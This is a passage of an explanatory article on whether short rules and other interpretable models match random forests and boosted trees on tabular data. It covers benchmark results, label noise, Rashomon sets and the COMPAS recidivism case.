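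On hepatitis, the rules score 2.5 points higher than the forest, a difference of about three patients. Even averaged over all ten splits, a score on 130 patients has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The forest also scores 1.2 points below the majority baseline, although the baseline may have shifted slightly when the researchers removed rows. This table is not enough to conclude that either model is better, or that either has learned much.

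On heart disease, one rule classified 23 of 30 patients correctly (76.7%) on one test split and 26 of 30 (86.7%) on another. The choice of rule learner mattered more than the choice between a rule and a forest. With median cuts, the formula search averaged 73.6%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points between splits, while the counting method reached 81.2%.

Chance affects results much less on large tables. For forest cover, the corresponding standard deviation is less than a tenth of a point, so the rule's 22.9-point deficit is certainly real for that test. Most of the tables on which rules and forests tie are small enough that chance could hide a true difference of a point or two. Votes and breast cancer are still good evidence for short rules, because the rules score more than 30 points above the baseline on both.

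The colon dataset has the fewest rows and by far the most columns, with 5,997 yes/no conditions. The reported accuracies are consistent with 62 samples, although the study lists 63. The rule classified 50 correctly, the forest 52 and XGBoost 45. With so many columns, some will match the labels of 61 training samples well by chance, and a rule learner can easily mistake them for real signals.

An early version of the study, *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via discretization and feature selection* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the testing procedure can matter on such tables. It reported 100% accuracy for the rule on the colon data, against 85% for the reference methods. On hepatitis it reported 85% for the rule, 77% for the forest and 62% for XGBoost. That version chose the number of attributes in a rule using the test rows, which favours rules that happen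 to suit those rows. The later version chose this number on separate validation rows. The rule's lead over the forest on hepatitis shrank from 8 points to 2.5, and the forest moved ahead on the colon data.

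## What do comparisons over many datasets show?

On a dataset of 130 patients, the random split into training and test data can determine whether a rule or a forest is more accurate. Averaging over dozens of datasets removes most of this chance variation. In 2018, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix compared random forests with logistic regression on 243 datasets, using default settings for both. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of the datasets, and its average lead was about three percentage points. They also noticed that the result depended on which datasets they included. Their benchmark did not include short rules, but some newer benchmarks do.

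### Forty-two datasets, twenty methods

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, tested 20 methods on 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection on the data-sharing platform OpenML. The datasets have between 500 and 67,557 rows. Each score is an average over five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. For every method and fold, a tuning program tried up to 30 settings in at most an hour. They also compared the methods, using default settings, on the 38 classification tasks of TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular models.

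The score on CC18 is macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the bank marketing data, a model that predicts a refusal for every customer has an accuracy of 88.5%. Its F1 is 0.94 for refusals but 0 for acceptances, so its macro-F1 is 0.47, or 47 out of 100.

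Besides RIPPER, CORELS and the familiar classifiers, the benchmark includes two methods that a reader can partly inspect. RuleFit extracts rules from many trees and gives each rule a weight in a regression. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one curve per attribute, and sometimes a few terms for pairs of attributes.

The researchers' own method, FLARE, uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. In an example from US census data, a person aged 27 counts as "young" to a degree of 0.92. The rule "age is young" has a weight of 1.13 towards an income of at most $50,000, so it adds 1.13 × 0.92 = 1.04 points. Other rules add or subtract points, and the total decides the label. The full version averages eight such models and keeps about 270 different rules. A smaller version has about 33, most of them with a single condition. Both versions are scoring systems built from rules,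 and much of their accuracy comes from the weights.

In the table below, an average rank comes from ordering the 20 methods on every dataset, with 1 for the best.

| Method | Macro-F1, CC18 | Average rank, CC18 | Average rank, TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 78.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 78.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| EBM | 77.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Random forest | 77.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
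| FLARE, about 270 rules | 77.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| RuleFit | 74.4 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FLARE, about 33 rules | 74.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| CART (decision tree) | 73.5 | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| RIPPER | 66.6 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| CORELS | 65.9 | 16.6 | 18.4 |

RIPPER and CORELS, the two programs that learn plain logical rules, score 11 to 12 points below the random forest on CC18. The 33-rule points score is about four points below the forest, level with logistic regression and a single tree. A model with 270 weighted rules matches the forest, but few people would read that many rules.

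Logistic regression has a lower average score than RuleFit but a better average rank. This can happen if it beats RuleFit by a little on many datasets and loses badly on a few, presumably those where no weighted sum of the features fits the pattern.

Rankings also depend on dataset size. Over both collections together, logistic regression has an average rank of 5.7 on datasets with up to 1,000 training rows, but worse than 8.8 on larger ones. FLARE's rank worsens less, from 4.8 to between 6.1 and 6.8. This is likely because a weighted sum has only one number to learn per column. A few hundred rows are often enough for that, while trees can use more rows to add detail.

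### Was the contest fair to short rules?

Some of the 11-point gap may come from the tuning. Giving rare labels extra weight in training can raise macro-F1, because the model then finds more of them. The tuning program could turn this weighting on for the forest, the boosted trees, CART and logistic regression, and FLARE uses it by default, but RIPPER and CORELS had no such setting. Without this weighting, if only one customer in nine accepts an offer, a model that minimises errors will often predict a refusal for nearly everyone, which keeps its accuracy high and its macro-F1 low.

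A third of the datasets also have between three and eleven labels. RIPPER and CORELS only handle yes/no questions, so the researchers trained one model per label. When more than one model predicted its own label for a case, or none did, the researchers chose the most common of the candidate labels. The results therefore probably understate how well these programs do on questions with two answers, such as whether a borrower will repay.

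CORELS finished on only 34 of the 42 datasets, and its average score covers only those. On the other eight, the researchers gave it rank 20, the worst possible. Leaving those eight out would improve its average rank only from 16.6 to about 15.8. The researchers also stopped its search after 100,000 steps, which may have been too soon to find the best rule list, let alone prove it was the best.

The equal time budget favoured fast methods. GRANDE, an ensemble of trees trained by gradient descent, typically took about 11 minutes to fit, so it could try only about five settings in an hour. XGBoost took a fifth of a second. GRANDE also failed to finish on six datasets, and without the penalty for these its rank would improve from 8.6 to about 6.7.

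Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested their own method and chose its components by comparing versions of it on these same 42 datasets, so its score of 77.7 is probably slightly too high. The 33-rule version was at a disadvantage because it ran with default settings while the competing methods were tuned, but tuning improved the full version by only 0.4 points.

FLARE and the random forest also tied on TabArena, each with the lower error on 19 of the 38 tasks. The boosted trees had a larger lead than before, and CatBoost beat FLARE on all 38. RIPPER and CORELS came last, but that means less here because TabArena mostly scores how well a model ranks cases, and these programs output only a label.

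On the binary classification tasks in TabArena, RuleFit and logistic regression both reached an average ROC AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.828 for the random forest. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) found a smaller gap on six popular datasets, using 1,000 random splits of each.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | RuleFit | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
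| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

RuleFit's ROC AUC is never more than 0.006 below the forest's on these six datasets. Versions of five of them are also in the November benchmark, where RuleFit's average macro-F1 over all 42 datasets was 3.4 points lower than the forest's. The choice of score may explain part of the difference between the two results, because macro-F1 depends on where a model puts its cutoff between "yes" and "no" and ROC AUC does not. Zhao and Welsch also tested their own method, which scored slightly below RuleFit on all six datasets.

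### Which datasets get in

Like the collection of Grinsztajn and colleagues, OpenML-CC18 leaves out easy datasets, which works against short rules. According to *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), a dataset in OpenML-CC18 must have between 500 and 100,000 rows and must not be artificial. No single column may classify it perfectly, and no decision tree may reach 100% in ten-fold cross-validation. The criteria for the earlier OpenML100 collection, described in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (2017), included no such test of difficulty.

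These requirements exclude most of the clearest successes of short rules. They exclude the mushroom data because trees classify them perfectly, and the MONK's problems because they are artificial. Jaakkola and colleagues found that their rules came within a point of the forest, or beat it, on four of 12 datasets. Three of these (votes in Congress, heart disease and hepatitis) have fewer than 500 rows. The fourth is bank marketing, where every model nearly always predicted a refusal. CC18 includes a larger version of that table, but models that tie in this way score low on macro-F1. CC18 also includes tic-tac-toe, because the usual tree programs make some mistakes on it.

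Dropping easy datasets is reasonable when the aim is to tell strong models apart, because a table on which every model scores 100% doesn't help. But those datasets matter to someone who wants to know how often a rule is good enough. The 11-point gap on CC18 was measured only on tables of at least medium size that a decision tree could not classify perfectly.

### What an average hides

In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested another fuzzy rule learner, FERL, on 30 datasets with five-fold cross-validation. Average plain accuracy was 86.6% for random forests, 85.6% for gradient boosting, 81.1% for logistic regression and 79.8% for CART, which had 175 leaves per tree. FERL averaged 83.2% with 143 rules, 79.2% with 43 and 77.8% with six.

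The six rules are two percentage points less accurate than a tree with 175 leaves and nearly nine points less accurate than the forest. Out of 100 cases, the rules get about 22 wrong and the forest about 13. The study describes no tuning of the rival methods, which may be why boosted trees did worse than the forest here but better in November.

NeuRules, another rule learner, shows how much a method's standing can depend on the benchmark. It learns a rule list, which averaged 19 rules in the August study. It was half a point behind CART in that study and nearly eight points behind in the November one. The same two researchers ran both comparisons but used different datasets, tuning and scoring.

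The August study also gives accuracies for single datasets. Here are some of them, with the average over all 30.

| Dataset | Columns | FERL, 43 rules | FERL, 143 rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 77.0 | 89.8 | 57.1 |
| Phoneme | 5 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 75.3 |
| Australian credit | 14 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| South African heart disease | 9 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 18 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 79.6 |
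| Handwritten digits | 64 | 77.5 | 90.9 | 96.1 |
| Twonorm | 20 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 97.7 |
| Average of 30 | | 79.2 | 83.2 | 81.1 |

On average across the 30 datasets, the 43-rule version is 1.9 points less accurate than logistic regression, but it is more accurate on 12 of them and less than a point behind on three more. The average deficit comes from five datasets: the digits, twonorm, the vehicles, texture and balance. On the other 25, the rules are ahead by about 0.3 points on average.

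An average can also mislead in the other direction. The 143-rule version leads logistic regression by 2.1 points, but would lead by 1.0 without the banana data, where the two labels form interleaved crescents that no straight line can separate. In twonorm, the best boundary is a slanted plane through 20 columns, so a weighted sum fits it exactly, while rules have to approximate it in steps. Both datasets are artificial, and CC18 would have excluded them.

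The advantage of the 143-rule version over logistic regression tended to shrink as the number of columns grew (a rank correlation of −0.37), but it was almost unrelated to the number of rows. More rules did not always help. On the South African heart disease data, which have only 462 rows, the larger version was 4.6 points worse than the smaller one.

Neither study compares a short rule directly with a forest on every dataset, so we can't count exactly how often the two tie. But the November study compares each method with the full version of FLARE, whose average score is almost the same as the forest's. The next table counts the datasets on which each method beat FLARE or came within half a point of it.

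| Method | Datasets on which it matched or beat the full FLARE |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 29 of 42 |
| Logistic regression | 12 of 42 |
| CART | 11 of 42 |
| RuleFit | 9 of 42 |
| FLARE, about 33 rules | 4 of 42 |
| CORELS | 1 of 34 |
| RIPPER | 0 of 42 |

Simple models thus match a strong one on roughly a quarter of these datasets if "simple" includes logistic regression and trees of any size, and on a tenth or fewer if it means at most a few dozen rules. RIPPER could have tied or beaten the forest on at most 13 datasets. On the other 29, the forest matched or beat FLARE and RIPPER was more than half a point behind FLARE, so RIPPER must have been behind the forest too.

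These shares are much lower than the four in 12 that Jaakkola and colleagues found. Their tables were mostly smaller, all had two labels, and they measured accuracy rather than macro-F1. The data do not show which of these differences matters most, so a single figure for how often rules tie would be misleading.

### Readable models against one another

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) had no method of their own to promote when they compared interpretable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used 216 datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, 79 of which are yes/no classification problems. For each of these 79, they tuned seven classifiers, including logistic regression, EBM, ordinary decision trees with at most six levels, and GOSDT, which searches for a provably optimal small tree.

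EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. The other models performed too similarly to rank reliably. The researchers then tried to predict which of two models would do better from properties of the dataset, such as its size, the balance of its labels and how much the classes overlap. On classification problems, these predictions were rarely better than guessing the average difference between the models. The researchers advise training several models and comparing them.

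Proving a tree optimal did not improve accuracy in this study. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the ordinary ones, and so easier to read, but they performed about the same or slightly worse and took roughly 100 times as long to train. The study did not include a random forest, so it can't be used to judge how far any of these models trail one. It also removed all artificial datasets, so a table with an exact hidden rule had little chance of being included.

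The creators of IGANN, a neural network that adds up one curve per attribute, reported that it could beat EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often better. They attribute the discrepancy to the earlier settings for EBM, which did not let it use any pairs of attributes.

The evidence for matching black boxes is strongest for models of this kind, which add up curves. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that tabular data involve no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Three of the six authors had helped to create IGANN, but the FLARE benchmark supports the conclusion for EBM, which tied with the random forest on CC18 and ranked well above it on TabArena. The conclusion does not carry over to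 short logical rules. Someone reading an EBM has to study a curve for every attribute, which means 50 curves for a table with 50 columns.

### The current leaders

Even CatBoost is no longer the most accurate choice for most tables. In September 2026, the ten best entries on TabArena were all either pretrained tabular models or automated systems that tune and combine many models, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name.

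Pretrained models are large neural networks that work like Phua's rule learner but output predictions instead of a rule. Developers train them once, on artificial tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the first TabPFN learned from millions of such tables and a rival, TabFM, from hundreds of millions.

In the report, TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 Elo points and the strongest version of AutoGluon, an automated system, by 130. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 62% and 68% of direct comparisons. TabPFN-3.5's developers measured these leads themselves. Some of the people who build and benchmark these models also work together. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of how general such models are, discloses that its authors include creators of TabPFN versions and maintainers of TabArena.

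The lead does not hold on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the slightly older TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on four, including diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on the other four, most clearly on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759).

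Some researchers have begun to make pretrained models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of such a model with a weighted average of the training labels, so a user can see which past cases contributed to a prediction and by how much. The modified model's accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.9%, within 0.2% of TabICL, the pretrained model used for comparison. The network still computes which cases are similar, and no short rule describes how.

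## Why is a simple model often as good as a complex one?

On several small tables, a rule with one to four attributes did as well as hundreds of trees, and on the 42 CC18 datasets a model that adds up curves tied with the random forest. Sometimes this is because the pattern behind the labels is simple. On tables about people, another reason is label noise, which is randomness in the label that the recorded attributes cannot explain. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job, which no model can predict from the table. Noise therefore limits the accuracy of every model and makes it harder to tell a good complex model from a mediocre one.

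### What random flips do to a comparison

Suppose model A is wrong about 5% of cases and model B about 10%. Someone then flips each label with probability *r*. A correct prediction becomes wrong with probability *r*, and a wrong one becomes correct with the same probability. A model with error rate *L* therefore ends up with an error rate of

*L*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *L*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*L*.

With *r* = 0.2, A's error rises from 5% to 23% and B's from 10% to 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. At *r* = 0.5 the labels are random and the gap is zero.

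A is still the better model, and an analyst with unlimited rows would still choose it. With limited rows, the choice depends on the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose A alone is right on 7.5% of cases and B alone on 2.5%, so they disagree on 10%. On *n* rows, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*n*). Flipping labels does not affect this, because it leaves the predictions as they were. For the gap to be twice its standard deviation, *n* has to be about

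4 × 0.1 / gap²,

which is 160 rows for a gap of 5 points and 444 for a gap of 3. The number of rows grows by the factor 1/(1 − 2*r*)². That is 2.8 at *r* = 0.2, about 6 at *r* = 0.3 and 25 at *r* = 0.4.

### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise leads analysts to simple models in four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. A classifier's loss on a case is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a model with error rate *L* has a loss with variance *L*(1 − *L*). For model A, flipping 20% of the labels raises this variance from 0.0475 to 0.177. On 1,000 rows, the standard deviation of A's measured error rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points.
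2. Larger variance means worse generalization. A program that picks the model with the lowest training error picks partly for luck, and noise leaves more room for luck. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error, and the bound grows with the variance. For 1,000 rows, a million good models, a 1% chance of failure and the variances above, it rises from about 5 points to about 9.
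3. Analysts notice the overfitting in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. Among so many good models, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

They tested the third step by flipping up to 25% of the labels in four real datasets. When they kept the depth of a CART tree fixed, the gap between its training and validation accuracy grew with the noise. When they used cross-validation to choose the depth, they got shallower trees as the noise increased. For gradient boosting, they got fewer trees.

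The noise in real tables is hard to measure, but Semenova and colleagues cite estimates of 8% to 38.5%. If the noise were uniform, an analyst would need 1.4 to 19 times as many rows as with clean labels. Real noise is rarely uniform, since some groups of people are harder to predict than others, but they prove that uneven noise also raises the variance.

### Counting the good models

The Rashomon set of a class of models contains every model in the class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) took the name from the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways.

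There are 16 possible functions of the attributes *p* and *q* in the 100-row table. The best one, "*p*", makes 18 errors, the next best, "*p* and *q*", makes 22, and the others make at least 33. With a margin of 10 points, the Rashomon set has two members and the ratio is 2/16, or 12.5%. The simpler class of functions that use at most one attribute has six members: always yes, always no, *p*, not *p*, *q* and not *q*. Only "*p*" is within the margin, so the ratio is 1/6, or about 17%.

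Label noise enlarges the set of functions close to the best one if the margin stays the same. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks the expected gaps to 60% of their former size. The function "*p* or *q*", which was 15 points behind the best, is now 9 points behind and joins the set. The set's share of the 16 functions rises from 12.5% to 19%.

The ratio of good models to all models falls quickly in larger classes because the total number of models grows so fast. According to the formula that Semenova and colleagues use, ten yes/no attributes allow 42 different decision trees with at most one level of splits, 14,442 with at most two and about 1.08 billion with at most three. The number of good trees also grows, but usually more slowly. Semenova and colleagues prove this for cases where every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and the table has enough uninformative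 columns.

They then measured the ratio on 19 datasets. For 14 of them, a program listed every near-optimal decision tree with a maximum depth from one to seven. For six, they studied linear models with one to four nonzero weights and counted distinct sets of predictions instead of models. One dataset was apparently used in both experiments. The ratio fell on every dataset as the models became more complex.

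A high Rashomon ratio among short rules doesn't show that any of them can match a forest, because the margin is relative to the best model in the same class. A class that contains only the rule "always no" has a ratio of 100%, however bad that rule is. Evidence that a short rule can match a forest has to come from the third step, where the analyst compares the classes on held-out rows.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) assume that every complex model has a simpler one that gives similar outputs. If the complex class has many good models that differ enough from one another, several simple models must then be good as well. They also found the same pattern on all 52 datasets they tried. As they enlarged the class, the best training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that fit nearly as well as the best one, stayed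 about the same or grew. Beyond a certain point, extra complexity stopped improving the fit and the ratio dropped.

Semenova and colleagues (2023) also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the near-optimal trees with up to four levels. On average, the count rose with the noise. Datasets that were already noisy, such as those on loans and rearrests, had more near-optimal trees than two of the MONK's problems, whose labels follow a rule almost exactly. Part of the increase is automatic, as with the 16 functions, because flipping labels shrinks every gap in accuracy between trees while the margin that defines "near-optimal" stays fixed. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and many good models comes from experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

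### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman criticized the common practice in statistics of assuming that a well-fitting model describes the process behind the data. Two statisticians can fit equally good models that describe different processes, so neither can be sure of having found the right one. But Breiman also believed that the most accurate models had to be complicated, and called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

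Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the two halves of this position are inconsistent. If a dataset has many good models, some of them are probably simple, and then the dilemma disappears. Rudin also distinguishes problems by how noisy they are. When the task is to recognise a chair in a photograph, the input determines the label, so there is almost no noise and a very complex model can keep improving. When the task is to predict a loan default or a crime, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and most methods reach similar accuracy.

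Starting in 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The regression also had the advantage that the power company's engineers could comment on it, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, gave Breiman similar evidence in a comment published in 2001. He wrote that all the models he fitted with between 27 and 36 attributes performed the same on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

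Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a complicated function without noise can leave very few good models. A forest's predictions are noise-free labels from such a function, so imitating a forest with a simpler model usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even when the original problem does not. Simple and complex models can still perform about equally well without noise if the classes are far apart, which is why almost every method does well on clean images of handwritten digits.

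Pretrained neural networks now lead the TabArena benchmark, so Rudin's claim that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems, and cannot, is too strong. On medical tables, though, they are only slightly better than boosted trees and sometimes worse.

### What counts as simple?

Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a dilemma between accuracy and simplicity because he had only linear models and greedily grown trees to choose from. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include decision trees optimized as a whole, point-based scores, and additive models with one curve per attribute. Linear models were about the best option for the manhole problem, but Rudin says that for many other noisy problems "more complexity is needed, but not much more."

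Rudin and colleagues illustrate the range with a dataset of loan applicants from FICO. The company released it for a competition to explain black-box models. The organizers did not expect anyone to find a model that was both accurate and interpretable. The dataset's two labels are about equally common.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3 |
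| Additive model with 11 attributes | 72.4 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8 |
| Optimized tree with seven leaves | about 72 |

The scores vary by roughly two points between test samples, so the models' ranking means little. The seven-leaf tree is the most relevant to logical rules because it is equivalent to a DNF rule with at most six terms. A fairly short rule is therefore enough on this dataset.

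The noise argument does not imply that this will happen elsewhere. Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that each of nine yes/no attributes matches the label 60% of the time, independently of the others. A points score that predicts the label favored by most of the nine attributes is right 73.3% of the time, and no model can do better. A rule that uses only three of the attributes can be right at most 64.8% of the time. The labels are very noisy and a simple model is optimal, yet the short rule is more than eight percentage points less accurate. A DNF rule equivalent to the points score would need 126 terms with five literals each.

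The CC18 results support the same conclusion. Rudin's argument explains well why the additive model tied with the random forest. It is also compatible with the much lower scores of RIPPER and CORELS, because a noisy label can still depend slightly on many attributes, so noise reduces the longer model's advantage without removing it.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out more formally when a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability appears. Without defining interpretability, they assume that somebody has marked some models in a large class as interpretable before seeing the training rows. They then compare two programs. One returns the model with the lowest training error in the whole class, and the other returns the model with the lowest training error among the marked models.

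A chosen model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which collecting more rows cannot reduce. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing the wrong model because the sample was limited. Restricting the class to interpretable models can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, because the best interpretable model can never beat the best model overall. But a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit, so the restriction often reduces the estimation error. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

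Whether a simple or a complex model does better can depend on the number of rows. Suppose the best short rule has an error of 20% and the best complex model 17%. Suppose also that with 1,000 rows, estimation error adds 1 point for the rule and 5 points for the complex model, and that both amounts shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, as the standard bounds do.

| Rows | Short rule | Complex model |
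|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% error | 22.0% error |
| 4,000 | 20.5% error | 19.5% error |
| 100,000 | 20.1% error | 17.5% error |

The rule wins on the small table and loses on the larger ones, although the problem is the same. Similarly, Jaakkola and colleagues found that their rules tied with forests on some small tables and did much worse on the largest, though those tables also differ in ways other than size.

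Dziugaite and colleagues add to Rudin's distinction between noisy and noise-free problems by noting that the larger class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n* if the class contains a model with almost no error. For example, a complex class might have a capacity of 100 and a simple class a capacity of 10, where capacity measures how many patterns a class can fit. With 10,000 rows, and leaving out constants, the bound for the complex class is 100/10,000, or 1 percentage point, if it contains a nearly error-free model. The bound for the simple class is √(10/10,000), or about 3 points, if it contains no such model. On clean labels, the simple class can therefore do worse on both approximation error and estimation error.

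The analysis proves that, with enough rows, restricting the choice to interpretable models cannot improve accuracy, and that it reduces accuracy whenever the best interpretable model is worse than the best model overall. It doesn't prove that interpretable models are generally less accurate. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives a condition close to Rudin's: a trade-off exists when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

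The cost can also be in computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues use the example of DNF rules with three terms. Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no program can reliably find an accurate three-term rule in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of attributes (unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe). But the task becomes easy if the program may write its answer in another form. Any three-term rule is equivalent to an "and" of many small "or" conditions. The loan rule "guarantor, or steady income and savings", for instance, becomes

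*(guarantor or steady income) and (guarantor or savings).*

A program can list every "or" of three literals and delete those that are false for at least one "yes" row. The "and" of the remaining ones is consistent with all the rows. For 20 attributes, the list starts with 64,000 conditions, so the result may be accurate but far too long to read. The number of rows needed to guarantee a good result grows with the cube of the number of attributes, but only linearly for the three-term rule. The hardness result concerns the worst case as tables get wider, and programs such as CORELS find optimal rules on tables with a few dozen conditions.

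*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drug-research study by Johansson and colleagues that covered 16 classification tasks. Random forests were the strongest models, but they beat the main transparent model, a rule-list program called Chipper, by less than 5% in accuracy on average and by about 0.1 or less in ROC AUC.

### Predicting rearrest in Florida

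Predicting recidivism, or reoffending, is the best-known case in this debate. ProPublica published records of people who received a COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The label is whether the police charged the person with a new crime within two years. According to *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, 3,471 of the 7,214 people reoffended by this measure, so always predicting "no" is right 51.9% of the time.

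Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records without missing data, and 46% of the people in them were rearrested. In ten-fold cross-validation, the CORELS lists, which use only age, sex and prior offences, predicted rearrest with 66.5% accuracy. COMPAS reached 66.0%, counting medium and high risk as a prediction of rearrest. The difference is about 35 people. Across test samples of about 690 people, both scores had a standard deviation of just under 2 points, about as much as chance alone would produce.

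When they allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS returned the same list for all ten training samples. As a DNF rule, it is

*rearrest if more than three priors, or if under 25 and two or three priors.*

Angelino and colleagues describe the accuracy of their rule list as comparable to that of COMPAS but give no figure. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a weighted sum of two attributes nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137 features. A Chicago Booth article on their work identifies the attributes as age and number of past convictions, and reports that the weighted sum was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict rearrest from short descriptions, and they were right 62% of the time.

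In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on 1,000 of the Florida cases and fitted their own logistic regression. The next table compares their results with those of Angelino and colleagues.

| Predictor | Inputs | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | age, sex, priors | 66.5 | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS | more than 130 questions | 66.0 | Angelino and colleagues |
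| COMPAS | more than 130 questions | 65 | Lin and colleagues |
| Logistic regression | five attributes | 68 | Lin and colleagues |
| Online participants, with feedback | five attributes | 64 | Lin and colleagues |

Angelino and colleagues also tried more complex models, including a random forest, a support vector machine and boosting, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of recidivism studies, likewise found that logistic regression performed similarly to more complex models such as random forests.

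Label noise is a good explanation for why the short CORELS list matched the more complex models. If noise caused all of the list's errors, a third of the labels would be random flips, and telling two models apart would take about nine times as many rows as with clean labels. But the experiment was also a weak test of complex models. Angelino and colleagues ran the forest with default settings on the same 13 yes/no columns from which they had built the conditions for CORELS, with age already cut into five bands. With so few columns, a forest can do little that a short list cannot. COMPAS was at a disadvantage too, because the rule lists learned from other people in the same county and its formula did not.

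The dataset has further weaknesses. Lin and colleagues point out that it records few attributes, and that those, such as age and past arrests, are strong predictors. The label is also a problem because a charge depends on the police as well as on the person. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses reconvictions instead, on the grounds that societal biases are common in arrest data.

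Comparing models by accuracy also does not show which groups bear the errors. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The CORELS lists have a similar imbalance, although they do not use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history explain the imbalance, since the Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

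How noisy a label is depends on which columns the table has. Lin and colleagues tested this with records from two other states that include education, employment and substance use. Adding ten such attributes hardly changed the accuracy of their logistic regression. Few people in these data had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for almost everyone, with or without the extra columns. But with the extra columns, the regression ranked people from low risk to high more accurately.

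## What does a yes-or-no answer leave out?

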